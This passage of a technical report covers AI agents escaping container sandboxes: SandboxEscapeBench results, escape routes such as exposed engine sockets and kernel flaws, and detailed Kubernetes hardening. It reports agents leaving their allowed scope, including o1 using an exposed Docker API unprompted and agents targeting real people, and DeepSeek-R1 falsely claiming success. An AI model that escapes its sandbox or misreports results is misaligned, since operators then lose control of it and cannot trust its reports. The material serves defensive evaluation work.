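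Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. UK AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several off-limits systems, according to OpenAI's account of those runs. It didn't specify how the agents could use the internet, and some of them still targeted real people. Clearer instructions may reduce such behaviour, but operators can't rely on them as a substitute for closing the internet connection.

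## How well do models find and use such mistakes?

SandboxEscapeBench measures, under controlled conditions, how often an agent finds a faulty setting when it looks for one. The incidents at the laboratories are a poor guide to this because they were unplanned and each environment was different. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and UK AISI released the benchmark in March 2026 and later added results for newer models. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent starts in a container with a known weakness and has to read a file on the host.

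### A container inside a virtual machine

A successful agent leaves its container, so a safe test needs a second barrier around the first. The benchmark runs each container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host:

1. Inspect starts the virtual machine and places the flag in a file on its disk.
2. Docker or Kubernetes starts inside the virtual machine, with one weakness deliberately built in, and launches the agent's container.
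3. The agent runs shell commands in the container. It knows where the file is but not what the weakness is.
4. The agent submits an answer. The run counts as a success only if the answer matches the flag exactly.

An agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine, away from the computer that runs Inspect. Exact matching keeps false claims of success out of the scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrongly claimed success in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers examined, and submitted 55 wrong answers in one run.

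Each task, whether it concerns Kubernetes, the container runtime or the kernel, has a difficulty grade based on how long a security professional who knows container escapes would need:

- Grade 1 (three tasks) covers obvious misconfigurations, such as an exposed engine socket, which take under ten minutes.
- Grade 2 (three tasks) covers well-known techniques that take 10 to 30 minutes.
- Grade 3 (seven tasks) requires knowledge of a specific weakness or several steps, and takes half an hour to two hours.
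- Grade 4 (two tasks) covers complex published flaws that need some research, and takes half an hour to an hour.
- Grade 5 (three tasks) covers kernel exploits and sophisticated runtime flaws, which take one to two hours.

One expert set these grades, and two more graded the tasks independently for the revised paper. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 of the 18 grades, but never differed by more than two grades. The scale is therefore usable but rough, especially in the upper half.

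### First results

The first version of the paper tested nine models, with five runs per model on each task. GPT-5 got the flag in 50% of its runs (95% interval 40% to 60%), Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% (39% to 59%), and GPT-5.2 in 27% (19% to 37%). Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got it in 18% (11% to 27%), and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16% (9% to 24%).

These averages cover tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in every run at grades 1 and 2. At grade 3, the two best models succeeded in about 40% of their runs, and no model solved any task at grade 4 or 5.

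The gap between misconfigurations and software flaws is even wider. Eight of the tasks rely only on misconfigurations. They cover privileged mode, the engine socket, a writable host directory, the three powerful Linux capabilities, the host's process list, and a service account that can create pods. The other ten rely on published software flaws dating from 2016 to 2024. Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 40 runs of the misconfiguration tasks, but in only 4 of 50 runs of the software flaw tasks, all using the same kernel bug. An operator who has left one of these eight settings open should therefore expect a model like Opus 4.5 to find it nearly every time, whatever the model's average score across all the tasks.

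Smaller models do worse, but mainly on the harder mistakes. Eight of the nine models used the exposed engine socket in every run, and the weakest, GPT-5-nano, did so in three of five runs. Haiku 4.5 always escaped from a privileged container but never through a writable host directory. Using a small model therefore gives little protection against an exposed socket.

With only five runs per task, the uncertainty is large. The paper uses Wilson score intervals, which give the range of true success rates that fit a result. If a model succeeds in all n runs, the lower end of its interval is n / (n + 3.84). For five runs that is 0.57, so a model that fails four times in ten could get a perfect result on one task. If all 15 runs of a three-task grade succeed, the lower end rises to 0.80. But pooling treats all runs as interchangeable, though the results depend much more on the task than on the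 run. The pooled intervals are therefore little help in predicting how the same models would do with a different set of 18 weaknesses.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a training update may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they couldn't check this. Reluctance may partly explain the result. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its full budget in 92% of the failed runs they examined, and about 46% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal. The Claude models never gave up early. GPT-5.2's score of 0.27 probably understates what it could do if it kept trying.

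### Newer models and crashed sandboxes

The revision added five newer models, four of which appear in its results table. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84% of its runs. In the table below, the first five rows are from the first version and the last four are from the revision.

| Model | Overall (95% interval) | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
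|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.16 (0.09–0.24) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 (0.11–0.27) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 (0.19–0.37) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 (0.39–0.59) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 |
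| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

The best models already had little room to improve on the misconfigurations, so almost all the progress is on software flaws. On the ten software-flaw tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, Opus 4.6 in 19 and Mythos Preview in 37. Some of this gain may come from the newer models being allowed to process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, not credentials) per run, while the older ones were limited to 2.5 million.

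In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, its sandbox crashed and commands stopped working. Half of these runs were on the two grade 4 tasks, which both involve Kubernetes, and this explains why the model unexpectedly did worse at grade 4 than at grade 5. There is no way to know how many of the 14 runs would have succeeded in a more stable sandbox, so its score of 0.84 may understate its ability.

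A crash is also a bad outcome for an operator. Among the newer models, 75 failed runs ended in a crash. In 18 of them, the entire virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel. On a shared Kubernetes node, an escape attempt that failed like this would take down every other pod.

The revised paper also gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, which is the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). That share grows with the number of attempts, so it needs explanation when it appears next to a success rate. It is not a correction of the earlier 0.49, which is the share of successful runs and is 0.52 in the revised table. The published rates imply 44 successes in both versions, out of 90 runs in the first and 84 in the second, so the rate changed because fewer runs were counted. Two of the 44 successes in the revised table are on a grade 5 task, although the paper's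 text still reports none at that grade.

### Token budgets, hints and retries

The average success rate across all tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Individual tasks can differ from this pattern. Successful runs with the DAC_READ_SEARCH capability all used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent had to do a minimum amount of work before it could succeed. For that task, one long attempt is better than several short ones. With the host's process list, successes came after very different amounts of work, so several short attempts may be better.

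An operator testing a configuration should allow for this. If an agent finds nothing within 100,000 tokens, it may simply have stopped too early.

Many runs in the first version cost about $1 each at the prices of the time, though those runs had the smaller budget.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 got a hint that named the weakness. The hint doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks, and the model used far fewer tokens. GPT-5 started faster with the hint but ended with about the same score as without it. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things about its environment when it searches unaided, and that a hint makes it narrow the search too soon. Two models are too few to settle this, but for models like Opus 4.5, finding the weakness seems to be a large part of the difficulty. An agent that can read the operator's deployment files may get the same kind of hint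 from them.

Retries can matter more than either. GPT-OSS-120B escaped through the service account with excessive permissions in two runs out of five, a rate of 0.4. If every attempt has a 0.4 chance of success and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.6ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.6ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one escape |
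|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

At $1 each, five attempts cost $5. An operator who starts many agents from the same faulty template provides the retries without meaning to.

The rate of 0.4 is uncertain because it comes from two successes in only five runs. The interval is 0.12 to 0.77, so the chance of an escape within five attempts could be anywhere from 47% to more than 99%.

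The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail. If a model lacks the knowledge for a task, it will keep failing for the same reason. Opus 4.5's 0.40 at grade 3 averages three tasks it nearly always solved and four it never solved. Five attempts at a randomly chosen grade 3 task would raise its chance from 40% to only about 43%, or three tasks in seven. Dependence can also help the agents. Those at OpenAI left each other notes, so a later attempt could start from what an earlier one had found.

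### Four unintended routes to the flag

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the flag in four unplanned ways. In two of them, the model logged in to the virtual machine over the network, using default credentials from the software that creates the machine. In the other two, it used a different published kernel flaw from the one under test, which was possible because a kernel old enough to have the intended flaw also had others. Opus 4.5 did this even though its container held ready-made code for the intended flaw.

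The researchers replaced the default credentials and closed the extra kernel routes. They also read the transcripts of successful runs, since a matching flag proves only that the agent read the file. Without that check, a success may reflect a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure, or just a mistake in the test. UK AISI concluded more broadly that even security-conscious teams can easily leave gaps in container setups.

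The default credentials were for a login service that ran on the host, so a review of the container's mounts and privileges would have missed them. Such a review would also miss an engine API open to the network.

### Ability and inclination

Every model in the benchmark was told that it was in a container and that its job was to get out. The prompt described the model as a researcher helping an ethical security company and allowed it to do anything necessary. Marchand and colleagues call the prompt minimal and free of coaxing. It is short, but it gives the model a respectable reason to attack. The scores therefore measure whether a model can escape and are almost no evidence of whether it would try to during ordinary work.

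How often escapes happen depends on what share of containers have a usable weakness, how often agents look for one, and how often they then succeed. Suppose 5% of an operator's containers have an exposed engine socket, agents look for a way out in 1% of their runs, and those that look always succeed whenever the socket is exposed. An escape would then happen in 0.05 × 0.01 of all runs, or one in 2,000. At 10,000 runs a day, that would be five escapes a day.

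The first two numbers are invented, and the benchmark can measure only the third. The incidents prove that the second isn't zero. OpenAI's o1 used an exposed Docker API although nobody had asked it to escape, and a prompt injection can give an agent a motive that its model lacks. The three numbers may also be linked, because noticing an unusual socket may lead an agent to look further. The operator has the most control over the first number, and removing the socket eliminates the risk from that route.

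The researchers planted the weaknesses, so the scores don't measure how common such weaknesses are. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and they had no reason to be discreet. In a real cluster, an alert might stop a clumsy attempt, but there may be little time to respond, since most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages. In other respects the test may understate the danger, because the agents had no search tool, no memory between runs and only a simple harness.

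No model found a new flaw in the container software or the kernel. This is only weak evidence that they couldn't, because every task had a known solution that was easier to find. The first version of the paper concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still appropriate isolation for the models of the time, but it advised developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. Both statements are reasonable, since few developers can be certain that their configuration is correct. However, the first was about GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and models have improved since.

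### Other tests and newer models

Anthropic's own researchers reached a similar view of Mythos Preview's skill with software flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that its ability to combine vulnerabilities into complete attacks worried them most. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt the model stands out so much, arguing that GPT-5.5 equals it on a range of cyber benchmarks. On SandboxEscapeBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 and Mythos Preview scored 0.84, and the two intervals don't overlap. Epoch AI also notes that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, improves only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

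SandboxEscapeBench covers only escapes from a container to its host, while most of the laboratories' incidents involved the network. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* is a separate set of tests that includes getting around a proxy and sending data out through DNS. In June 2026, *AI Code Sandboxes* noted that no equivalent benchmark yet tested agents against gVisor or Firecracker, two stronger forms of isolation. *AgentEscapeBench* now includes Firecracker and web browser sandboxes. The model builds an escape in one virtual machine, and the benchmark runs it in a fresh one, which should prevent a damaged environment from affecting the score.

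Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* offers some evidence on flaws that nobody planted. It describes 197 challenges with no known solutions, set against current, widely used software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of them when tested without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the released version. Irregular rated the model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and still limited against hardened targets.

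In one challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to a sandboxed runtime and had to run code outside it. Irregular doesn't name the product, which may not have been a container. In the runtime's public source code, the model found a bug fix added 55 minutes before the test began. It suspected that the installed version was still vulnerable, and built a working escape about four hours into the test. The developers didn't release the fix until four days after making it, so even an operator who installed every release immediately would have been exposed until then.

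## How should a Kubernetes cluster be configured to run a model's code?

Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in all 40 benchmark runs where escape required only a misconfiguration. Admission control can reject a pod with such a misconfiguration before it starts. Kubernetes provides ready-made rules for this, the Pod Security Standards, but a pod that meets the strictest of them can still have a service account token, unrestricted network access and no memory limit.

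### From request to running pod

When a harness needs a container for its agent's commands, it sends a pod description to the API server, which handles the request in this order:

1. It identifies the sender from a token or certificate.
2. It checks, usually through RBAC, whether the sender may create pods in that Kubernetes namespace.
3. Mutating admission controllers can change the description. One of them fills in the default service account and attaches its token, unless someone has switched this off.
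4. The API server checks that the description is well formed.
5. Validating admission controllers accept or refuse the pod but can't change it. One refusal is enough to reject the request.
6. The API server stores the accepted pod, and Kubernetes starts it on a node.

Admission controllers check requests to create, change or delete objects, but not requests to read them. If an agent's token allows it to list secrets, no admission rule will prevent that. Admission control also acts only at the time of the request, so a pod that started before a rule existed keeps running with its old settings.

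Operators can add their own rules in two main ways. A webhook sends each request to a separate policy program. If that program is down, a webhook configured to ignore failures lets the request through. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy runs inside the API server, so it doesn't depend on another program. However, it has no effect until the operator creates a second object that binds it to the cluster or to certain namespaces.

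### The three Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes defines three levels of rules for pods, called the Pod Security Standards. A built-in admission controller, introduced in version 1.22 (Kubernetes, 2021), applies the level that an administrator sets with a label on the namespace:

`pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted`

Unless the administrator has changed the cluster's default, a namespace without this label accepts any pod. The levels are:

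- Privileged forbids nothing. It is meant for system software such as network plug-ins and storage drivers.
- Baseline forbids privileged containers, hostPath volumes, ports opened directly on the node, and sharing the node's network or process list. It also forbids switching off the system-call filter. According to Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement*, the manual of a company that manages Kubernetes clusters, a container can use only about 14 Linux capabilities at this level.
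- Restricted includes all of baseline's rules. Containers must also run as an ordinary user, drop all capabilities, name a system-call filter and block programs from gaining extra privileges. They can add back only the capability to listen on low-numbered ports. The level also limits which types of volume a pod can use.

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* describes its baseline policy as easy to adopt and meant for non-critical applications. Baseline forbids the pod settings that correspond to seven of the eight misconfigurations in SandboxEscapeBench, including the engine socket, which a pod normally gets through hostPath. The eighth is a service account that can create pods, which RBAC has to prevent. An agent's namespace should use the restricted policy, because baseline allows containers to run as root.

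### What the restricted level leaves open

The restricted level limits a pod's privileges on its node and leaves several other settings alone. In Kubernetes' *Mapping PodSecurityPolicies to Pod Security Standards*, "No opinion" marks the fields that a level doesn't restrict, such as a read-only root file system and the choice of runtime. Each remaining gap needs its own rule:

| Left open by restricted | Rule that closes it |
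|---|---|
| Service-account token | An admission policy that requires automatic mounting to be off and refuses manually attached tokens |
| Network access | A default-deny network policy |
| Processor, memory and storage use | A ResourceQuota on the namespace, which makes every container declare limits |
| Writable root file system | An admission policy that requires a read-only one |
| Choice of runtime | An admission policy that requires a particular RuntimeClass, the object that tells the node which runtime to use |
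| Unlimited running time | A deadline in the harness's template, which an admission policy can require |
| Host directory behind a PersistentVolume | RBAC that lets only administrators create PersistentVolumes |

The last gap is that Restricted forbids hostPath volumes in the pod's own spec but allows the pod to claim a PersistentVolume, which an administrator may have pointed at a directory on the node.

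Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a sample policy for agents. It requires processor and memory limits and the gVisor runtime, which puts a separate kernel program between the container and the node's kernel. It forbids tokens, whether Kubernetes attaches them automatically or someone attaches them by hand. The policy also covers preparatory and debugging containers. In one test case, the API server rejects a request that combines a harmless main container with a privileged preparatory one.

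The sample does not require a read-only root file system or limit storage or running time. It also checks only the Sandbox objects described below, so anyone who can create ordinary pods can bypass it. Pods without host networking can often still reach the metadata service, so the sample's claim that forbidding host networking effectively blocks that service is too optimistic.

### A specification that admission refuses

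The namespace `agents`, used in the earlier network example, now has the restricted label. A developer adapts a pod description from an old build server:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: agent-run
  namespace: agents
spec:
  hostNetwork: true
  containers:
  - name: shell
    image: registry.example.com/agent-tools:latest
    command: ["sleep", "infinity"]
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
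    volumeMounts:
    - name: cache
      mountPath: /cache
  volumes:
  - name: cache
    hostPath:
      path: /var/cache/build
```

The API server refuses the pod for seven reasons. The Baseline Pod Security Standard would already refuse `hostNetwork`, `privileged` and `hostPath`. The `hostPath` field makes the node's build cache writable from the container, so the agent could tamper with files that later builds use.

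The other four reasons are fields missing from the description, which doesn't require an ordinary user, drop the capabilities, name a system-call filter or block privilege escalation. If the developer deletes the three dangerous fields and adds the four missing ones, the restricted level accepts the pod. The pod would still have a token, no limits and a writable root file system, and it would share the node's kernel.

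### The corrected specification

A bare pod has no built-in clean-up, so the safe version uses a Job, an object that runs a pod until its task ends:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: agent-run-0417
  namespace: agents
spec:
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 1800
  backoffLimit: 0
  ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 300
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        role: agent
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
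      enableServiceLinks: false
      restartPolicy: Never
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      securityContext:
        runAsUser: 10001
        runAsNonRoot: true
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault
      containers:
      - name: shell
        image: registry.example.com/agent-tools@sha256:<digest>
        command: ["sleep", "infinity"]
        env:
        - name: HOME
          value: /work
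        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "2"
            memory: 4Gi
            ephemeral-storage: 6Gi
        securityContext:
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
        volumeMounts:
        - name: work
          mountPath: /work
        - name: tmp
          mountPath: /tmp
      volumes:
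      - name: work
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 4Gi
      - name: tmp
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 1Gi
```

The first fields control how long the run lasts:

- `activeDeadlineSeconds` ends the run after 30 minutes. Time spent waiting for a node or downloading the image counts.
- `backoffLimit: 0` and `restartPolicy: Never` stop Kubernetes from starting the container again after a failure.
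- `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` deletes the Job and its pod five minutes after the Job ends.

The next fields apply to the whole pod:

- `role: agent` is the label that the earlier `allow-mirror` policy selects, so the pod can reach the package mirror and nothing else.
- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` leaves out the token, and `enableServiceLinks: false` leaves out environment variables that list the addresses of other services in the namespace.
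- `runtimeClassName` selects gVisor. A cluster without it can omit this line and set `hostUsers` to false, but the container then shares the node's kernel.
- `runAsUser` and `runAsNonRoot` make the container run as an ordinary user, and `seccompProfile` selects the runtime's default system-call filter.

The remaining fields describe the container and its storage:

- `image` ends in a digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name.
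- `command` keeps the container alive while the harness runs the agent's commands in it.
- `HOME` points to a writable directory, because many tools save settings and caches there.
- `limits` sets the maximum use of processor, memory and disk. The container slows down at the processor limit. The kernel kills a process if the container exceeds its memory limit, and the kubelet removes the whole pod if it uses too much disk.
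- `capabilities`, `allowPrivilegeEscalation` and `readOnlyRootFilesystem` remove the remaining privileges and prevent changes to the image's own files.
- The two `emptyDir` volumes hold the project and temporary files, and Kubernetes deletes them with the pod.

A pod specification can't limit how many processes the pod runs. An agent can easily start thousands by mistake, so the operator has to set that limit in the kubelet's configuration on each node.

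The harness should normally delete the Job as soon as it has collected the results. The deadline is there in case the harness crashes. When a program deletes a Job through the API, Kubernetes by default leaves the Job's pods running, and the Job's deadline no longer applies to them. To delete the pods too, the harness must set the propagation policy to Background or Foreground.

DevToCash's *AI Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes* (2026), a practitioner's guide with a similar design, starts a new Job for every script the model writes. This suits short calculations, but a coding agent needs its files to persist between commands, so one Job per task is more practical. The guide also sets a quota of five running pods and 30 Jobs in the namespace. Finished Jobs count toward the quota until Kubernetes deletes them five minutes later, so an agent stuck in a loop can start at most about six scripts a minute.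 Such a quota also limits how many times a model can try to escape if the Job template is faulty.

The built-in controller enforces the restricted level only on pods, so if a Job's pod template breaks a rule, the API server accepts the Job but rejects its pod. The reason appears in the Job's events. If the namespace has a `warn` label, the developer also sees a warning when creating the Job.

### Dividing the cluster

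The harness should run in a different namespace from the agent's commands, or preferably in a different cluster. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes this division in Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect evaluations. A trusted pod called the runner makes all calls to the model. It uses a short-lived token and a proxy, so it never holds the model provider's API key. The agent's pods have neither a key nor the proxy's address. Hawk returns an error if a user tries to put an API key in an evaluation's configuration.

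Separate namespaces let the operator apply different permissions, quotas and Pod Security levels. Namespaces alone aren't a security boundary, because pods from different namespaces can share a node's kernel and, without a network policy, connect to each other. Nodes, PersistentVolumes and cluster-wide roles also don't belong to any namespace. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that on a shared node, a kernel flaw could let one customer's code read another's data in memory or on disk.

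METR's sandboxes share a namespace, which METR warns "is not itself a boundary". Only network rules, which apply at the sending pod, stop one run from contacting another.

If untrusted code runs on its own nodes, an agent that takes over a node won't find the company's other workloads there. A taint keeps ordinary pods off the agents' nodes, and a node selector keeps the agents' pods on them. Google Cloud's *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox* says that the default group of nodes in Google's managed Kubernetes service can't use gVisor, so operators who want gVisor there need a separate group anyway. Dedicated nodes usually still run monitoring and network pods, and an agent with root on the node could steal their tokens, so those pods should have few permissions.

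A separate cluster has its own API server, so cluster-admin there gives no rights in other clusters. A separate cluster is the better choice for models that are good at hacking. Models such as Mythos Preview can exploit many published software flaws, so an operator who is late with patches should assume that such a model could take over a node. But a separate cluster is little help if it stores credentials for the others, as one cluster at Hugging Face did.

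The agents' cluster should have no network route to production and no credentials for it. The harness can fetch the results itself, and a reviewer or a separate test system can check them before anyone merges or runs the code. METR blocks the company's internal network and the metadata service for every sandbox, regardless of the task's configuration, so a configuration mistake can't expose them.

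### Inspect's Kubernetes sandbox

UK AISI offers plug-ins that let Inspect run an agent's commands in Docker, in Kubernetes or in full virtual machines. The Kubernetes plug-in is for larger and more complex tests and can start and stop containers as needed. According to *inspect k8s sandbox*, UK AISI designed the plug-in for its own infrastructure, and other organisations may have to modify it or adopt some of the institute's conventions.

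Inspect also protects the harness from the output of an agent's commands. A command can have a time limit, and UK AISI tells sandbox developers to cut off output at 10 MB by default, because a command that prints endlessly could otherwise fill the harness's memory.

In the plug-in setup that METR's documentation describes, each run of a task, called a sample, gets its own set of pods. The task's author defines the pods in a configuration file, and Hawk turns the network settings into policies for Cilium, a network plug-in. By default, a pod can reach only the other pods in its sample and the cluster's DNS service, which may itself be a way out. Setting the network mode to "none" blocks DNS too.

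The runtime is easier to get wrong. If a task doesn't define its own containers, the plug-in's default container uses gVisor. If the task's author defines a container without naming a runtime, Hawk's standard level uses the node's default. This is normally runc, which lets the container share the node's kernel. Kubernetes has no cluster-wide default for RuntimeClass that would prevent this, so METR tells users to check the final configuration before assuming that gVisor is active. Operators can set a default in Hawk or choose its strict level, which always uses a stronger runtime.

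### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox is an extension for running agents' environments on any Kubernetes cluster. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it in November as an official project of the Kubernetes group responsible for applications. In March, Kubernetes (2026) still described it as in development. The installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Overview* now use version 1.0.2, although the API is still labelled beta.

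The extension adds four kinds of object:

- A Sandbox is a single pod with a fixed name and, optionally, storage that survives restarts. The operator can pause and resume it.
- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable description of such a pod.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes running in advance.
- A SandboxClaim takes one of them from the pool for a user or an agent.

Despite its name, the project relies on a separate runtime to isolate the code, such as gVisor or the microVM-based Kata Containers, and the operator has to select one. The introductory example specifies no runtime, so on most clusters it would create an ordinary container.

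The defaults also depend on how someone creates the sandbox. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* says that sandboxes made from a template get no service-account token unless the template enables it. If someone creates a Sandbox directly, its pod gets a token by Kubernetes' usual default. The automatic network policy also applies only to sandboxes made from a template.

That policy accepts incoming traffic only from the project's router. It blocks outgoing traffic to internal addresses and the metadata service, but allows traffic to the public internet. Kubernetes calls this policy a "strict Secure Default". It protects the operator's network, but would not have prevented the incidents at Irregular, in which models attacked outside companies. For an offline agent, the template needs its own network policy with an empty list of outgoing rules. Even the hardened template in Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*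 allows DNS.

A Sandbox does not expire unless the operator sets an expiry time. When a directly created Sandbox expires, Kubernetes deletes the pod but by default keeps the Sandbox object and its storage, including anything the agent left there. This default makes sense for a developer's long-running workspace, but not for untrusted code. If each run should start clean, the operator has to set the shutdown policy to Delete.

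Google's managed version has more requirements. The sample template in Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* marks several lines as required, including those that turn off the token, ban root, and place the workload on gVisor nodes. Operators who install the open-source project themselves have to enforce such rules with an admission policy.

### Start-up time, broken tools and exceptions

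Starting a fresh pod for every run takes time. Kubernetes has to find a node with enough room, download the image if the node doesn't have it, and start the runtime. If every node is full, the cluster may have to add a machine first. Warm pools avoid most of this delay by keeping sandboxes started in advance, but a claim that adds its own environment variables or storage can't use a waiting sandbox, so a new one has to be started.

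Warm pools can also delay security fixes. When the operator corrects a template, waiting sandboxes keep the old settings by default, and the next agents may be given those sandboxes. Setting the pool's update strategy to Recreate replaces the waiting sandboxes immediately. Kubernetes never replaces sandboxes already in use, so the operator has to delete them to remove the old settings. Changes to the template's network rules apply without replacing any sandboxes, because all the template's sandboxes share one policy.

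Many tools fail under strict settings. Package managers that need root or write to system directories don't work in the corrected specification, so the operator has to install system packages when building the image. Agents can still install many language libraries under `/work`. Port forwarding, which developers use to connect to a program inside a pod, is also unavailable under gVisor or Kata Containers, according to Kubernetes.

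Some tools keep running but give wrong results. In one of Hawk's strict configurations, a proxy accepts each connection before it contacts the destination, so a port scan reports every port as open. This could spoil a test of hacking skills without causing an error. METR advises putting tasks that need more network access in a separate evaluation set that uses a different runtime.

When a restriction breaks a tool, teams have a reason to ask for an exception, and the standard levels make narrow exceptions difficult. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* offers no level between baseline and privileged, because the extra privileges that applications need vary too much. A team that needs one additional capability may relabel the whole namespace as privileged, which also lets pods mount host directories and use every other dangerous setting. Administrators can also exempt a user, a namespace or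 a RuntimeClass from the checks. An exemption for a RuntimeClass covers every pod that names it, including pods the administrator did not have in mind when granting it.

Research on agent sandboxes offers little help with configuration mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that their enforcement mechanisms all depend on the policy author being honest and don't address errors in the policy itself.

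An operator can put a tool that needs an exception in its own namespace, on its own nodes, with an admission policy that allows only the extra capability. The exception should have a named owner and an end date. Hawk similarly lets a task have stricter isolation than the rest of its evaluation set but not looser, so a task that needs looser isolation has to go in its own set.

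## When is a container not enough, and what do gVisor and virtual machines add?

A pod that passes every admission rule still depends on the software that runs it. On most nodes, runc starts all the containers, and they share one kernel. An exploitable flaw in runc or the kernel can let an agent escape even a correctly configured container.

### Three flaws in runc

Sarai (2025) announced three such flaws on 5 November in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, and the maintainers fixed them the same day in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Each flaw lets an attacker bypass runc's limits on writing to special files that control the kernel, which can lead to a full escape. The CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, warns in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker could then take over the node's kubelet and, through it, every other pod on the node.

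To use these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, for example by supplying its image or its Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image. An agent that writes Dockerfiles can do this, unlike one that only runs commands in a container started from a fixed template, so the build service needed the update most urgently.

Running a container as an ordinary user, or in a user namespace that leaves out the host's root, protects against two of the three flaws. CNCF lists these settings as mitigations for all three, but Sarai doesn't list them for CVE-2025-52881. For that flaw, he suggests running runc itself without root, and he found that neither AppArmor nor SELinux stops the full attack. He adds that the developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from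 such containers as security bugs.

### The kernel flaws of 2026

CVE-2026-31431, the flaw that led Docker to change its default system-call filter, is usually called Copy Fail. Kernel developers committed a fix on 1 April 2026, and the flaw became public on 29 April. No Linux distribution had shipped a fixed kernel by then, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026). The fix had been visible in the kernel's public source code for four weeks, while most operators had no package to install. The Record, a security news site, reported that patches began to reach users on 30 April. Attackers were soon using the flaw, according to a US government warning covered in heise online's *Linux vulnerability "Copy Fail" is already being attacked*.

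A second flaw in the same area of the kernel, Dirty Frag, became public on 7 May. Its discoverer published a working exploit after the plan for a coordinated release failed, and The Record reports that Dirty Frag too allows container escapes. A related flaw called Fragnesia became public within a week.

Rebuilding the container image doesn't fix any of these kernel flaws. Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains this for Copy Fail. The operator has to update the kernel on every node, which normally means restarting the node and moving its pods.

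Good settings can still block some kernel attacks. Another flaw, CVE-2026-23111, affected standard clusters in Google's managed Kubernetes service but not the default configuration of Autopilot, where Google manages the nodes. Google Cloud warned that Autopilot clusters might become vulnerable if the operator switched off the system-call filter or allowed the network administration capability.

Turning a published kernel flaw into a container escape used to take a specialist. In *Do containers still contain?*, the security blogger raesene (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a write-up of a recently patched flaw, CVE-2026-46243, with code that made an ordinary user root on a host. He asked whether the flaw could also be used to break out of a container and gave the model virtual machines to test in. The model produced a working escape in two hours, at a cost of $13. He now assumes that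 anyone who can run code in a container can reach the host, and an agent in a container can always run code there.

### A kernel between the agent and the host

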